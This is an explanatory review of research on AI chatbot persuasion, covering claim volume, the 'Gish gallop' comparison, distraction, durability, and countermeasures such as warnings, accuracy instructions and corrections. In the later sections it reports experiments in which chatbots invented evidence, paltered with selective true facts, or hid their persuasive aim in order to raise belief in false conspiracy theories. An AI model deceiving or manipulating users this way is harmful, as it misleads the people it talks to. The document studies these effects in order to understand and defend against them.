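| Rebuilding a railway line | 2.70 | 3.75 | 3.47 |

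The weak arguments helped the case for the cultural centre but hurt the case for the railway, where the strong argument was a journey 30 minutes shorter and the weak ones included fewer curves and less vibration. Obermaier and Koch suggest that the "weak" arguments for the cultural centre weren't weak enough. Participants rated them 0.78 points below the strong one on a five-point scale of strength, compared with 1.31 points for the railway. In a later experiment on health checks, moderate arguments added to the effect of a strong one and weak ones reduced it.

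The averaging formula can produce both of the patterns that Obermaier and Koch distinguish in these results, adding and averaging. In the invented example, moderate claims raised the resident's opinion slightly and weak ones lowered it. A single rule may be enough to explain the results if it includes people's initial opinions.

Psychologists also use the term "dilution effect" for the way irrelevant details weaken people's judgements of a person. If the Dunmarsh resident averages, the date Eastlow built its town hall could likewise leave her a little less convinced.

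### Is there a limit to how many arguments help?

In *When Three Charms but Four Alarms*, marketing researchers Suzanne Shu and Kurt Carlson proposed a limit of three claims. They showed people between one and six positive claims about a politician or a product, such as shampoo or breakfast cereal (Prus, 2014). Three claims made the best impression. From the fourth on, people became sceptical and their impression got worse, according to *The power of three is the most persuasive* (Jacob, 2014).

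The limit of three doesn't apply when people believe the source has no motive to persuade them, or when they lack the spare attention to infer that someone is trying too hard, according to *In Marketing Three's a Charm*, a summary of the work by the business association CBIA. *When the "Charm of Three" Fades* (2022) replicated the effect, but only among consumers who weren't picturing what the advertisement described.

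Advertising claims also differ from claims in policy arguments. "Leaves hair shinier" rests on the advertiser's word, so a fourth such claim mostly shows how keen the advertiser is to sell. The resident could look up the collision figures from Eastlow, and they bear directly on whether the speed limit works.

Catapano, Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala found a more general reason why extra arguments may not help. In the first of three experiments, 369 people saw a social media post that gave either three or nine arguments for a brand of iced coffee. People who saw nine arguments thought the poster was more expert, which made them like the coffee more, but also more biased, which made them like it less. The two effects nearly cancelled out. Ratings of the brand rose slightly, and interest in trying it didn't change.

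The other two experiments used restaurant reviews. Ten positive reviews from one person persuaded readers no more than one did. Most people (84%) expected a reviewer to post only one review of a restaurant, and a second review made the reviewer seem both more expert and more biased. Catapano concludes that people become suspicious once someone exceeds what is normal for the setting. *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025), a later paper from the same line of research, describes the inference of bias as an inference about the source's intent to persuade.

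If the limit depends on norms, it could be much higher for a chatbot than for a restaurant reviewer. Chatbot users expect long, detailed answers and may not take a list of ten facts as a sign of an ulterior motive.

Experiments on correcting doubtful beliefs are the closest to a chatbot's task, and they found no such limit. Some guides for fact-checkers had advised using only a few counterarguments, for fear that too many would make people cling to their belief. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues tested this advice in three experiments, published in 2019 as *Refutations of equivocal claims*. Four to six counterarguments reduced belief at least as much as two did. Only relevant counterarguments had an effect, so people weren't simply responding to the number of them.

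### Evidence across many studies

Reviews of the research mostly favour including evidence in persuasive messages. In a 1988 review of fifty years of studies, John Reinard concluded that evidence fairly consistently makes messages more persuasive. Daniel O'Keefe statistically combined the results of many experiments in a 1998 meta-analysis and found that messages were somewhat more persuasive when they spelled out their supporting arguments more fully, and also when they identified their sources.

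Stiff, in *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, used a meta-analysis of supporting information to compare the elaboration likelihood model with an alternative based on Daniel Kahneman's theory of attention. In Kahneman's theory, mental capacity expands to meet demand, so people can weigh arguments and cues at the same time. Stiff found support for two of the alternative's predictions. If the alternative is right, the resident can examine the chatbot's claims while also being impressed by how many there are.

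These reviews help explain why the information prompt worked so well in the *Science* study. But they are weak evidence about claim volume because, like the experiments that took facts away from chatbots, they mainly compare messages that have evidence, or fuller support, with messages that don't.

### What the theories predict for 37 claims

The table shows what each theory implies for a listener who hears the unconstrained AI's 37 claims instead of the constrained AI's 12. Shu and Carlson stated the limit of three outright. The other implications are extrapolations, because the researchers who proposed the theories worked with far fewer arguments.

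| Theory | 37 good claims instead of 12 | If the extra 25 are weak |
|---|---|---|
| Elaboration likelihood model, careful listener | More persuasive | Less persuasive |
| Elaboration likelihood model, shallow listener | More persuasive, if she notices the difference | Just as persuasive as good ones |
| Persuasive arguments theory | More persuasive, if the claims are new to her | Little gain |
| Adding | Much more persuasive | Slightly more persuasive |
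| Averaging | Slightly more persuasive | Less persuasive |
| Limit of three | No gain, or a loss | No gain, or a loss |
| Expertise and bias | Little change, if 37 seems excessive | Little change or a loss |

With the invented numbers from the speed-limit example, adding and averaging give very different results. If the resident averages the claims, 12 strong ones move her from 40 to 80, and 37 strong ones move her to 86. If the additional 25 are only moderate, she ends at 74, lower than with the 12 alone. If each strong claim instead adds 6 points, 12 of them already take her to 112 on a scale that stops at 100. A pure adding rule must therefore fail well before 37 claims, unless each claim adds very little.

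The contest's result counts most clearly against the limit of three. The unconstrained AI averaged almost six claims per message and persuaded more than the constrained AI, which averaged about two. However, the limit may apply only when listeners have attention to spare, because someone struggling to keep up with 37 claims might never wonder why there are so many.

Strong dilution also looks unlikely. If listeners average the strength of claims, the AI's additional claims must have been good enough on the whole to keep raising opinion, or the longer replies must have helped in some other way. The claims only had to seem good. Listeners rarely noticed errors, so a false but impressive figure would have counted as a strong claim in the average.

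The length heuristic is harder to judge. Anyone can see that one reply is five times as long as another, but few people would notice whether they had read 12 claims or 37. If people were persuaded by how long a reply looked, the number of words should predict persuasion better than the number of claims, but in the contest it was a weaker predictor. This is some evidence against a pure length heuristic, although people might also judge by how many figures and names they see.

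A single listener may also respond in more than one way. The Dunmarsh resident could closely examine the claim about the 40-second delay, because it concerns her drive home, and be impressed by the number of other claims, all 36 of them, without examining each one.

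## Are listeners informed or overwhelmed?

Listeners are probably both informed and overwhelmed, in proportions that nobody has measured. They seem to respond to the content of the claims, as they would if they were being informed, although some of the claims are false. Long, fast replies may also leave them little room to object. Critics who call this a Gish gallop are right about the volume of claims, but their explanation of why it persuades has less support.

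### Where the term comes from

The anthropologist Eugenie Scott coined "Gish gallop" while directing the National Center for Science Education, an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution. In *Debates and the Globetrotters* (1994), she urged scientists to turn down public debates with creationists such as Duane Gish of the Institute for Creation Research. The creationist would speak for 45 minutes or an hour, and the scientist could not correct all the errors in the time that remained.

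The tactic works because a claim is quicker to make than to answer. A debater can say in a few seconds that radiometric dating doesn't work, but a scientist has to explain what radiometric dating is before defending it. If each claim takes 15 seconds to make and 90 seconds to answer, an opponent would need four and a half hours to answer 45 minutes of claims.

Bad claims work as well as good ones because the opponent has to spend time on both. In a later description reported by the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), Scott said that the galloping debater produces "a ton of information, accurate or not".

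The audience then treats silence as a concession. Scott calls this the "Yeah, but..." syndrome. Even if the scientist answers the points about fossils and radiometric dating, people go home wondering why the scientist didn't answer the one about polonium halos (tiny marks in rock that some creationists cite as evidence against an old Earth).

*Gish gallop* (2024), an entry on the word-history site Wordorigins, dates the term's spread beyond creationism to about 2010. It quotes the physicist Greg Gbur, who thought the tactic worked because most people are swayed by the amount of "evidence" and don't look closely at the details. This differs from Scott's account, in which the audience notices that some points went unanswered.

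The entry also describes a related tactic called "squid ink", in which the torrent of facts is accurate and relevant. If the distinction is worth keeping, a chatbot that gets 96% of its claims right, as GPT-5.6 Terra did, is closer to squid ink than to a Gish gallop.

### How well the label fits a chatbot

Parmy Olson applied the term to AI in her column in The Star, writing that researchers had prompted chatbots to "overwhelm users with information". The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information* used the same verb for the same experiments. But the information prompt didn't include an instruction to overwhelm users, and the *Science* study doesn't show that anyone felt overwhelmed. In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford prefers a more ordinary reading of such research, that people tend to adjust their views to new evidence.

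The table compares Gish's debates with the AI conversations in the 2026 contest.

| | Gish's debates | AI conversations, 2026 contest |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to answer the claims | A scientist on stage | The listener |
| Who judges the case | An audience, mostly on Gish's side | The same listener |
| Longest stretch without a reply | 45 minutes to an hour | One message, 294 words on average |
| Checking what the persuader said | From memory or notes | By scrolling back |
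| Limits on time | The organisers' timetable | Ten turns at most, and no pause longer than four minutes |

In some ways, the chat resembles the remedy that Scott recommended. She wanted debates on one narrow topic at a time, with ten minutes for one side, five for a rebuttal and two for a response. She was also happy to meet creationists on radio and television, where she could stop Gish and ask a question. The Dunmarsh resident can ask a question after every message, such as whether a new bypass explains the fall in Eastlow's collisions.

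The unconstrained AI answered in under a second, with nearly six claims per message. At the debaters' pace of 54 words in 95 seconds, a listener would need about three and a half minutes to give each of six claims a 20-word answer. A typical conversation in the contest lasted 14 minutes and six turns, which leaves under two and a half minutes per turn, including reading time. Listeners can't have answered most of the claims, even though nobody was hurrying them.

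Challenging the AI may also produce more argument instead of a concession. MIT Sloan describes a study in which Boston Consulting Group employees tried to check a language model's suggestions for a business case. Its responses defended the original answer more strongly as the employees challenged it harder.

Still, leaving a claim unanswered hurts the resident less than it hurt the scientist. The resident has no audience to lose, and she can leave six claims unanswered and keep her opinion. The volume of claims can change her mind only through some psychological effect on her.

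### Four ways that volume could persuade

When they discuss how long the effects last, Hackenburg and colleagues raise a fourth explanation, that listeners have too little time to object. The table gives each of the four explanations a short name and shows what it predicts for the Dunmarsh resident.

| Explanation | Why more claims persuade her | If the extra claims are weak | If she gets more time to think | What she could tell a friend a week later |
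|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added evidence | Each claim is another reason | They add little | Good claims persuade at least as well | Several reasons |
| Better odds of a match | One claim is more likely to meet her particular worry | They add little | The matching claim still works | The one reason that mattered |
| Number as a cue | A long list looks like a strong case | They work as well as good ones | The effect shrinks if she starts examining the claims | That there was a lot of evidence |
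| Blocked objections | She can't think of her objections, or state them, fast enough | They gain the most | The effect shrinks | Very little |

Under the first two explanations, she is responding to the content of the claims, but that doesn't make her well informed. If the chatbot invented the Eastlow figures, she has reasoned sensibly from false information and knows less about speed limits than before. A finding that people weigh what the AI tells them would rule out a Gish gallop in Scott's sense, but it wouldn't show that the conversation helped them.

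### Distraction and fast speech

In the 1960s, psychologists began testing whether people are easier to persuade when something keeps them from forming objections. In 1964, Leon Festinger and Nathan Maccoby published experiments in which students heard a speech attacking college fraternities. Some watched a film of the speaker, while others heard the same speech as they watched an amusing, unrelated silent film. Fraternity members who watched the amusing film tended to end up less favourable to fraternities than those who watched the speaker, though not at every college they tested. Festinger and Maccoby concluded that the amusing film had used up attention that fraternity members would otherwise have spent arguing back.

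Richard Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock showed in 1976 that distraction can also make a message less persuasive. Students listened to a message about tuition fees while recording where an X flashed on a screen, and the researchers varied how often it flashed. More distraction increased agreement when the message was easy to argue against, and reduced it when the message was hard to argue against. Distraction suppresses whatever a listener would have thought, which is mostly objections to a weak message and mostly agreement with a strong one.

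Stephen Smith and David Shaffer found a similar reversal with fast speech in 1991. Speaking quickly made a message more persuasive to students who disagreed with it, because they had less chance to find flaws in it, and less persuasive to students who already agreed, because they had less chance to think of their own reasons to support it.

If AI's long, fast replies work by blocking objections, they should help most with weak claims and hostile listeners, and could backfire with strong claims and friendly listeners. The evidence on hostile listeners is hard to interpret. In the *Science* study, people who initially disagreed with the policy moved further than average, but they had more room to move on the scale. Stanford University (2025) reports that AI-written messages in experiments by Robb Willer's group had their strongest effects on people who already supported the policies. This is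 evidence against the blocking explanation, but written messages that need no reply put little pressure on readers.

Reading also differs from listening to fast speech because readers can set their own pace and go back to a sentence they missed. The AI's speed can keep them from objecting only if they let it hurry them, for instance by skimming a 294-word reply because another one is coming. Paid survey participants may well skim, but confirming this would require data on their reading times.

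### Do people argue back?

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that in the 2026 contest, the AI's long, rapid messages may have left listeners less opportunity to evaluate claims and argue back than human persuaders' shorter, slower messages did. The timings make this plausible. Coached debaters took about 110 seconds to reply and averaged 4.7 turns, so their listeners spent more than eight minutes waiting, with the conversation still on the screen. The AI's listeners had no such pauses. Capping the AI restored the pauses and reduced its effect, which fits this explanation. But the cap also removed two-thirds of the claims, so the result fits the other explanations too.

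People may also argue less with AI because they believe it is an AI, regardless of how many claims it makes. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's first position. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded.

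In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than people, often because they thought it had no real opinions or had fixed ones. They saw little point in arguing with it, which Tomaino concludes is partly why AI persuades. The same kind of model wrote to both groups, so the number of claims can't explain the difference. Unlike the opponent in a Gish gallop, who lacks the time to object, these participants lacked a motive.

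This suggests another possible explanation for the throughput experiment's result. Listeners rated the capped AI as more human, so they may also have been more willing to argue with it. According to Stanford University, Zakary Tormala and a colleague, Lu, found that people are more receptive to opposing messages labelled as AI because they see AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading.

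Other experiments found no such advantage. Costello and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which chatbots reduced conspiracy beliefs by similar amounts whether participants thought their partner was an AI or a human expert. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* reports in its full title that the reduction occurred "despite" people perceiving the chatbot as AI. Perhaps reluctance to argue matters most when people have little at stake, as with morning exercise, and less when they would defend a belief harder, such as a theory about who killed Kennedy.

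Volume doesn't seem to prevent people from arguing back once they have a reason to. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told participants about the chatbot's aim and instructions, participants reported counterarguing about half a point more on a seven-point scale, and the chatbot's effect on their opinions roughly halved. The chatbot had no information about who had received the warning. However, it made only about 8.5 claims per conversation, and participants rated their counterarguing after giving their final opinion, so those who noticed that they hadn't changed their minds might have assumed that they had argued back.

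In one version of their conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues presented the conversation to participants as a debate with the AI. If the chatbot's success depended on people not arguing, this should have weakened it, but belief fell by 11.9 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version. The debate framing's effect on persuasion could be anything from a 3.6-point reduction to a 4.9-point increase.

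### How believers resisted the debunking chatbot

In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on their own analysis of transcripts from the first conspiracy-debunking study (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which the chatbot wrote 1.4 million words. They wanted to know how some participants had resisted the chatbot, and found that resistance was central among those most invested in their theory.

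In the examples Wardle and colleagues give, the believers rarely answer particular facts and instead dismiss the chatbot. One called it a model that "can't distinguish nuance" and takes whatever people tell it as the truth. Another thought it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows". Some argued that liberals had programmed all AI chatbots. The researchers call the first kind of response negative anthropomorphism, in which people attribute human failings such as gullibility to the machine and use them as a reason to ignore it.

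This is a sensible defence against volume. If most of 26 claims rest on official sources, a believer who distrusts those sources can answer most of the claims with one objection. Scott's scientist could not do the same, because the audience would have seen it as evasion.

Another participant wrote, "I can't argue with a computer." That could be the exhaustion a Gish gallop is supposed to produce, or the feeling Tomaino describes, that a machine will never change its mind. Either way, this person did not give in, so an account of persuasion based on blocked objections has to explain how being unable to answer an argument leads someone to accept it.

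Wardle and colleagues worry that such encounters could strengthen some beliefs. They chose the quotations as illustrations and don't say how common each response was, so we can't tell from the transcripts what share of people felt overwhelmed. In the transcripts, the chatbot often asked open questions, affirmed what people said and summarised it back to them, which Gish's debates left no room for. These techniques come from a style of counselling called motivational interviewing.

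### Signs that people weigh the claims

If listeners respond to evidence, those who are more willing to revise their beliefs should move further. Costello and colleagues tested this with unused data from their 2024 study. About 12 days after the conversation, participants had answered six questions on actively open-minded thinking, the disposition to change one's beliefs when the evidence goes against them. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher moved about 3.7 points further (interval 0.5 to 7.0).

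The result fits the informing view, but it isn't strong. Costello and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit with and without the link. It was 1.09, so the data fit about equally well either way. They also measured open-mindedness last, and people who had just changed their minds may have described themselves as more open-minded afterwards. That seems unlikely to fully explain the link, because people who had talked about something else scored about the same on average. Even people one standard deviation below average in open-mindedness moved by 12.2 points, so the chatbot's effect didn't depend on unusually open minds.

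Jones and colleagues' experiments with AI and human advisers seem to point the other way, toward shallow thinking. Of the traits in their questionnaire, a low "need for cognition" (how much a person likes effortful thought) had the clearest link to being persuaded.

But both results can be right. Advisers in those experiments sometimes argued for wrong answers, and someone who enjoys working through a problem is more likely to spot one. The debunking chatbot mostly had good evidence for its claims, so thinking harder would lead people towards its conclusion. Similarly, thinking made the students in Petty, Wells and Brock's study less persuaded by weak messages and more persuaded by strong ones.

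People's own explanations also favour the informing view. After the first conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues asked 584 participants whose belief had fallen what they had found persuasive. Most pointed to facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own claims, and far fewer to the AI's trustworthiness or expertise. Among the 474 whose belief hadn't fallen, common complaints included a lack of depth and too little evidence, which people overwhelmed by evidence would be unlikely to report.

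These explanations are weak evidence, because someone swayed by the sheer number of facts would also say that the facts persuaded her. Ratings of how much people learned have the same problem. A quiz on the topic before and after the conversation would be better evidence, especially if it included questions about some of the chatbot's errors.

In the second conspiracy experiment, people who had already heard the case against their belief moved about as much as everyone else. This fits the added-evidence explanation less well, because they should move less if claims persuade by being new. However, the arguments they had heard may have been different from the chatbot's, or worse. Participants who rated the earlier counterarguments as weaker moved less, by 3.5 points for each standard deviation in the rating, perhaps because they found the chatbot's arguments weak too.

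Even if people learn something, it may not help them judge the next doubtful claim. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with AI reduced people's belief in misinformation but did not lastingly improve their ability to tell true claims from false ones.

### Does the persuasion last?

Another test is whether the change in opinion lasts, because the elaboration likelihood model predicts that persuasion through careful thought will outlast persuasion through a cue. Someone who thinks a message through connects its reasons to things she already knows, so she can rebuild her new opinion later even if she has forgotten the message. If the Dunmarsh resident gave way because the reply looked impressive, she has nothing to rebuild her opinion from once the impression fades. If she couldn't think of her objections in time, they may come to her the next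 morning. In 1992, Curtis Haugtvedt and Petty found a difference of this kind between people who enjoy thinking and people who don't. Both groups changed their attitudes about equally at first, but two days later the first group had kept more of the change.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the listeners from their three opinion experiments to rate the same policies again, and 2,782 of them did. Five to ten months had passed (median ten). Among those who returned, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), or 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (interval −1.1 to 1.9), or 5%.

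Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if the AI had persuaded by leaving less room for careful evaluation, its effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' effect, and it didn't. This is a fair argument against the idea that the AI works by blocking objections, but the estimates are too imprecise to make it strong evidence. The share of the human effect that remained at the follow-up could be anywhere from nothing to about a quarter. If both effects had kept 14% of their original size, the AI's would still have been about 0.8 points larger at the follow-up, which is within the interval (0.5 to 2.4) around the measured difference of 1.5 points. The data therefore don't show that AI persuasion lasts longer, and they are also consistent with it fading slightly faster.

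The comparison also assumes that people who talked to a human thought more deeply. They had more time to think, but some may have spent it on something else.

The loss of 86% of the AI's effect also doesn't show that the persuasion was shallow, because people forget facts they understood. The resident could forget the 40-second figure by summer, get stuck behind a slow van, and return to her old opinion. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Together with the 86% loss, this suggests gradual fading over many months, although the studies used different models and policies. If people had simply been too hurried to think of objections, they should have thought of most of them within days.

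The conspiracy experiments produced the most durable change. According to Costello and colleagues, the effect in their 2024 study was much the same two months later. In the version of that conversation they ran for *Just the Facts*, the chatbot made about 26 claims, so persuasion that uses many claims doesn't necessarily fade. The effect may have lasted longer than changes in policy opinions because the beliefs are of a different kind. Someone who learns why the Apollo flag seemed to wave has lost a reason for doubting the moon landing and is unlikely to regain it in daily life. Opinions about speed limits depend on how much weight people give to time and safety, which can change with every journey.

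Comparing the capped and uncapped AI at the follow-up would be a sharper test than comparing AI with people. The uncapped AI was 4.2 points more persuasive at first. If that extra persuasion came from blocked objections, it should disappear sooner than the rest. But so little of any effect remained after ten months that researchers would have to follow up after a week or two.

### Which explanations still fit

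All four do, at least as partial explanations, and they may apply to different people or even to different claims in one conversation.

The explanation that listeners are too overwhelmed to object fits the contest better than the conspiracy experiments. People who read a single message have no further replies to keep up with and can think for as long as they like, yet a single message had about 79% of the full conversation's effect on conspiracy beliefs. Shorter replies didn't detectably weaken that effect either. The explanation remains possible for policy questions, where the AI wrote 37 claims in quick succession and most people had less to defend.

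The cue alone does not easily explain the lasting change in conspiracy beliefs, or the finding that rebutting a believer's own reasons predicted persuasion when the number of specific facts did not. It could still contribute to persuasion on policies that people care little about. Undetected errors don't help distinguish between the explanations, because a false figure that sounds right would be equally persuasive to a careful reader who can't check it and a careless one who doesn't try.

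It is harder to tell whether more claims persuade by adding evidence or by raising the odds that one fits the listener, because both explanations predict that good claims persuade and that more of them persuade more. The importance of rebuttal favours the second explanation, at least for conspiracy theories. Asking people which claims had moved them would help a little. If most named the same one or two every time and ignored the rest, the other claims would have served mainly to make sure that the right one was included.

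Researchers could test whether the AI persuades people by leaving them too little time to object. They would keep all 37 claims and the 294-word messages, but open the reply box only after 90 seconds and ask some participants to write down their objections while they wait. If the AI persuades by hurrying people, the delay should make it less persuasive, and writing down objections should reduce its effect further. If it persuades with good evidence, the resident will use the 90 seconds to think about the bypass, ask about it, and still change her mind if the answer satisfies her.

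## What weakens the effect of a claim-heavy case?

Warning people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them can halve its effect on their political opinions. Instructing a chatbot to use only accurate claims removed about two-thirds of its ability to spread conspiracy theories, and later corrections reversed the beliefs it had created. Only the cap on speed and length in the 2026 contest worked by reducing the number of claims, cutting the AI's claims from about 37 to 12 and its effect by 4.2 points.

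### Checking takes longer than claiming

A chatbot can state a claim in a fraction of a second, but a person who wants to check it has to find a source, read it and compare it with the claim. In the 2026 contest, the unconstrained AI made about 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation and took less than ten seconds in total to write its side. If each check takes two minutes (an assumption, and probably too low for an obscure study), the listener needs 74 minutes to check them all, more than five times as long as the conversation.

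At the same two minutes per claim, one person working full-time would need more than eight years to check the 466,769 claims in the *Science* study. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model to do the checking, and it still took about seven weeks.

A listener can still catch false claims by checking only a few. Suppose the Dunmarsh resident checks five of the 37 claims at random, which takes ten minutes. If 11 of the 37 are false, about the rate in the most persuasive conditions of the *Science* study, she has an 85% chance of catching at least one. If only two are false, her chance is about 25%. Spot checks therefore work best against persuaders who make many false claims, provided that finding one makes her doubt the claims she didn't check.

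Developers can also make checking easier. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people asked an AI health assistant a question and got a wrong answer. Some had no way to verify the answer, and some saw only a small icon warning that it might be incorrect. Others had a button for checking the evidence, which some could ignore and the rest had to click before going on.

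The icon alone made no difference. Trust in the AI fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those given a choice clicked. People who choose to click may already be more doubtful, so some of the fall could reflect that doubt rather than the effect of clicking. A compulsory button avoids this problem because people who trust the AI have to click it too.

Such a tool affects the listener's vigilance and makes that vigilance easier to act on. But Liao and Sundar tested it on one answer to one question. The Dunmarsh resident would have to use it 37 times or trust a program to check all the claims for her.

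People who rely on an AI to judge news may become worse at judging it alone. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real. Talking to an AI improved their accuracy by 21% while they had its help, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start. All 67 used the AI, so boredom or harder items could also explain the decline.

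### Allowing only true claims

Developers can also try to stop the model from making false claims. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true from 0 to 100, and only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 took part. A chatbot then argued either for the theory or against it. An automated check classed 91% of the theories as false, so a chatbot arguing for a theory was usually arguing for something false.

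The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. The claim counts below are averages across all conversations in each experiment and include only concrete, checkable claims relevant to the theory.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory, points | Fall in belief when it argued against, points | Clearly false claims when arguing for | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
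| Safeguards removed, free to invent evidence | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 12.9 |
| Standard, free to invent evidence | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 12.6 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 12.0 |

When the chatbot could invent evidence, it raised people's belief in their theories about as much as it lowered it, so the truth had no advantage on average. However, the largest changes were more often toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

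The accuracy instruction left the case against the theories about as persuasive as before, but it cut the effect of the case for them from 11.9 points to 4.6. The number of claims fell only from 12.6 to 12.0, so volume alone does not explain the weaker effect.

In 14.8% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to argue for the theory, it didn't, and it often ended up arguing against it. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, while the averages imply a rise of nearly 8 points in the rest. By that rough calculation, a little under half of the drop in persuasive effect came from the model not arguing for the theory, and the remainder from a less persuasive case.

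The case was probably less persuasive because much of the best evidence for a false theory has to be invented. A chatbot arguing for a 20 mph limit in Dunmarsh has plenty of true facts to use, while one arguing that the council faked the collision records would have only suggestive ones, such as a missing file. This would also explain why accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion in the 2026 contest, since there are usually true facts that support a policy.

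But the instruction may have changed more than accuracy, for instance by making the model hedge. In the first two experiments, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points, close to the full effect. Accuracy wasn't randomly assigned within those experiments, so this only hints that true claims can support a false theory quite well. The change of participants between the second and third experiments is unlikely to explain the drop, because the third group responded normally to the case against their theories.

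Telling a chatbot to be accurate affects whether each claim is true, but doesn't prevent the claims from misleading together. With that instruction, the chatbot still raised belief by 4.6 points. It used mostly true claims but chose suggestive facts and left out their context. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues call this paltering, and fact-checkers would struggle to flag it because no single statement is wrong.

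Some models limit what they argue without being instructed to. In the fourth experiment, four newer models were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Whether a model argued for the theory clearly mattered, but someone who wants to spread a falsehood can avoid the models that refuse. Making more false claims did not make a model more persuasive. Among the three models that usually complied, Gemini had the highest share of false claims (89%) and the smallest effect, while Claude had the lowest share (41%) and the largest effect.

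### Correcting the claims afterwards

The same experiments tested a correction on people who had heard the case for their theory. These people read that the AI might have used false information, then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o that had the whole transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim.

In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points from its level after the persuasion, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, belief fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below its starting level. The false beliefs were easy to reverse, at least within minutes of being formed. A correction might do less if it came a week later, after the resident had repeated the claims to her neighbours.

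The correction showed people that claims were false, but it also made them warier, because they learned that the chatbot had misled them. The experiments can't separate these effects. Correcting claims also usually takes more effort than making them, but the experiments removed this imbalance because the correcting AI knew every claim and could answer as quickly as the first AI had made them. Outside a study, a fact-checker seldom has the transcript of a private conversation.

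### Telling people what the chatbot wants

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether that is enough. They randomly divided 1,500 British adults into three groups and had each person talk to the same chatbot about one of 60 policies. One group saw no label. Another saw a prominent card and banners identifying the chatbot as an AI. The third saw the same label with an explanation that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, argue with facts and hide its goal.

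| Group | Rise in support, points | Claims per message | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 | 2.00 | 8.0 |
| AI label | 13.1 | 1.98 | 8.4 |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 | 2.04 | 8.9 |

Labelling the chatbot as AI made no detectable difference, probably because 98% of the unlabelled group had realised they were talking to one. Disclosing the chatbot's aim and instructions reduced the persuasive effect by 6.8 points (interval 4.4 to 9.2), or about half.

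Claim volume alone does not easily explain this result. People who knew the chatbot's aim chose to talk for longer, so they received slightly more claims than the others, and those claims were almost as accurate. Yet the chatbot persuaded them half as much. They were also about twice as likely to disagree openly, with 15.5% using a phrase such as "not convinced" at least once, compared with 7.1% of those who saw no disclosure. The disclosure weakened the chatbot's effect by making people more vigilant.

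Some of the reduction might come from pride, because people who know that a chatbot tried to change their minds may not want to report that it succeeded. A follow-up a few weeks later would help show how much of the reduction was real.

A general warning about AI persuasion can work about as well as a more specific one. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that AI models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments on housing and other political topics, the warnings cut the change in opinion by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, also telling people which side the chatbot would take had no detectable further effect. The warnings didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in AI.

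The timing of a warning may also matter. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports a test of warnings about manipulative chatbots, given either in advance or at the moment of manipulation. Compliance fell most when the warning appeared at the moment of manipulation and people could simply dismiss it. Making people write a response to the warning had no detectable extra benefit.

Vigilance also weakens honest persuasion. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) instructed ChatGPT to argue truthfully against economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some of the 2,144 participants first read that the chatbot's training data favoured the political party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning cut persuasion by 28% (interval 16% to 40%). People who saw it wrote more and argued back more, but were not noticeably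 more dismissive.

### Why a warning may not protect a conspiracy belief

Costello and colleagues found no such protection in the first of their two *Just the Facts* experiments, where GPT-4 argued against theories that people already believed. They told 132 participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief fell by 9.1 points in this group and by 10.9 points in the group given the standard instructions, a difference that chance could explain.

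| What people learned beforehand | Topic | Loss of persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's aim, its method and its order to hide the aim | UK policies | 54% |
| That AI may persuade and select its evidence | US politics | 48% |
| That ChatGPT favours the other party | Economic misconceptions | 28% |
| That the AI will try to change their mind | Conspiracy theories | 16%, not statistically significant |

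The conspiracy experiment was too small to reliably detect a loss like the 28% in the economics experiment. A loss of more than half is less likely, because the researchers estimated a probability of 97% or more that the warned group kept at least half of the standard effect.

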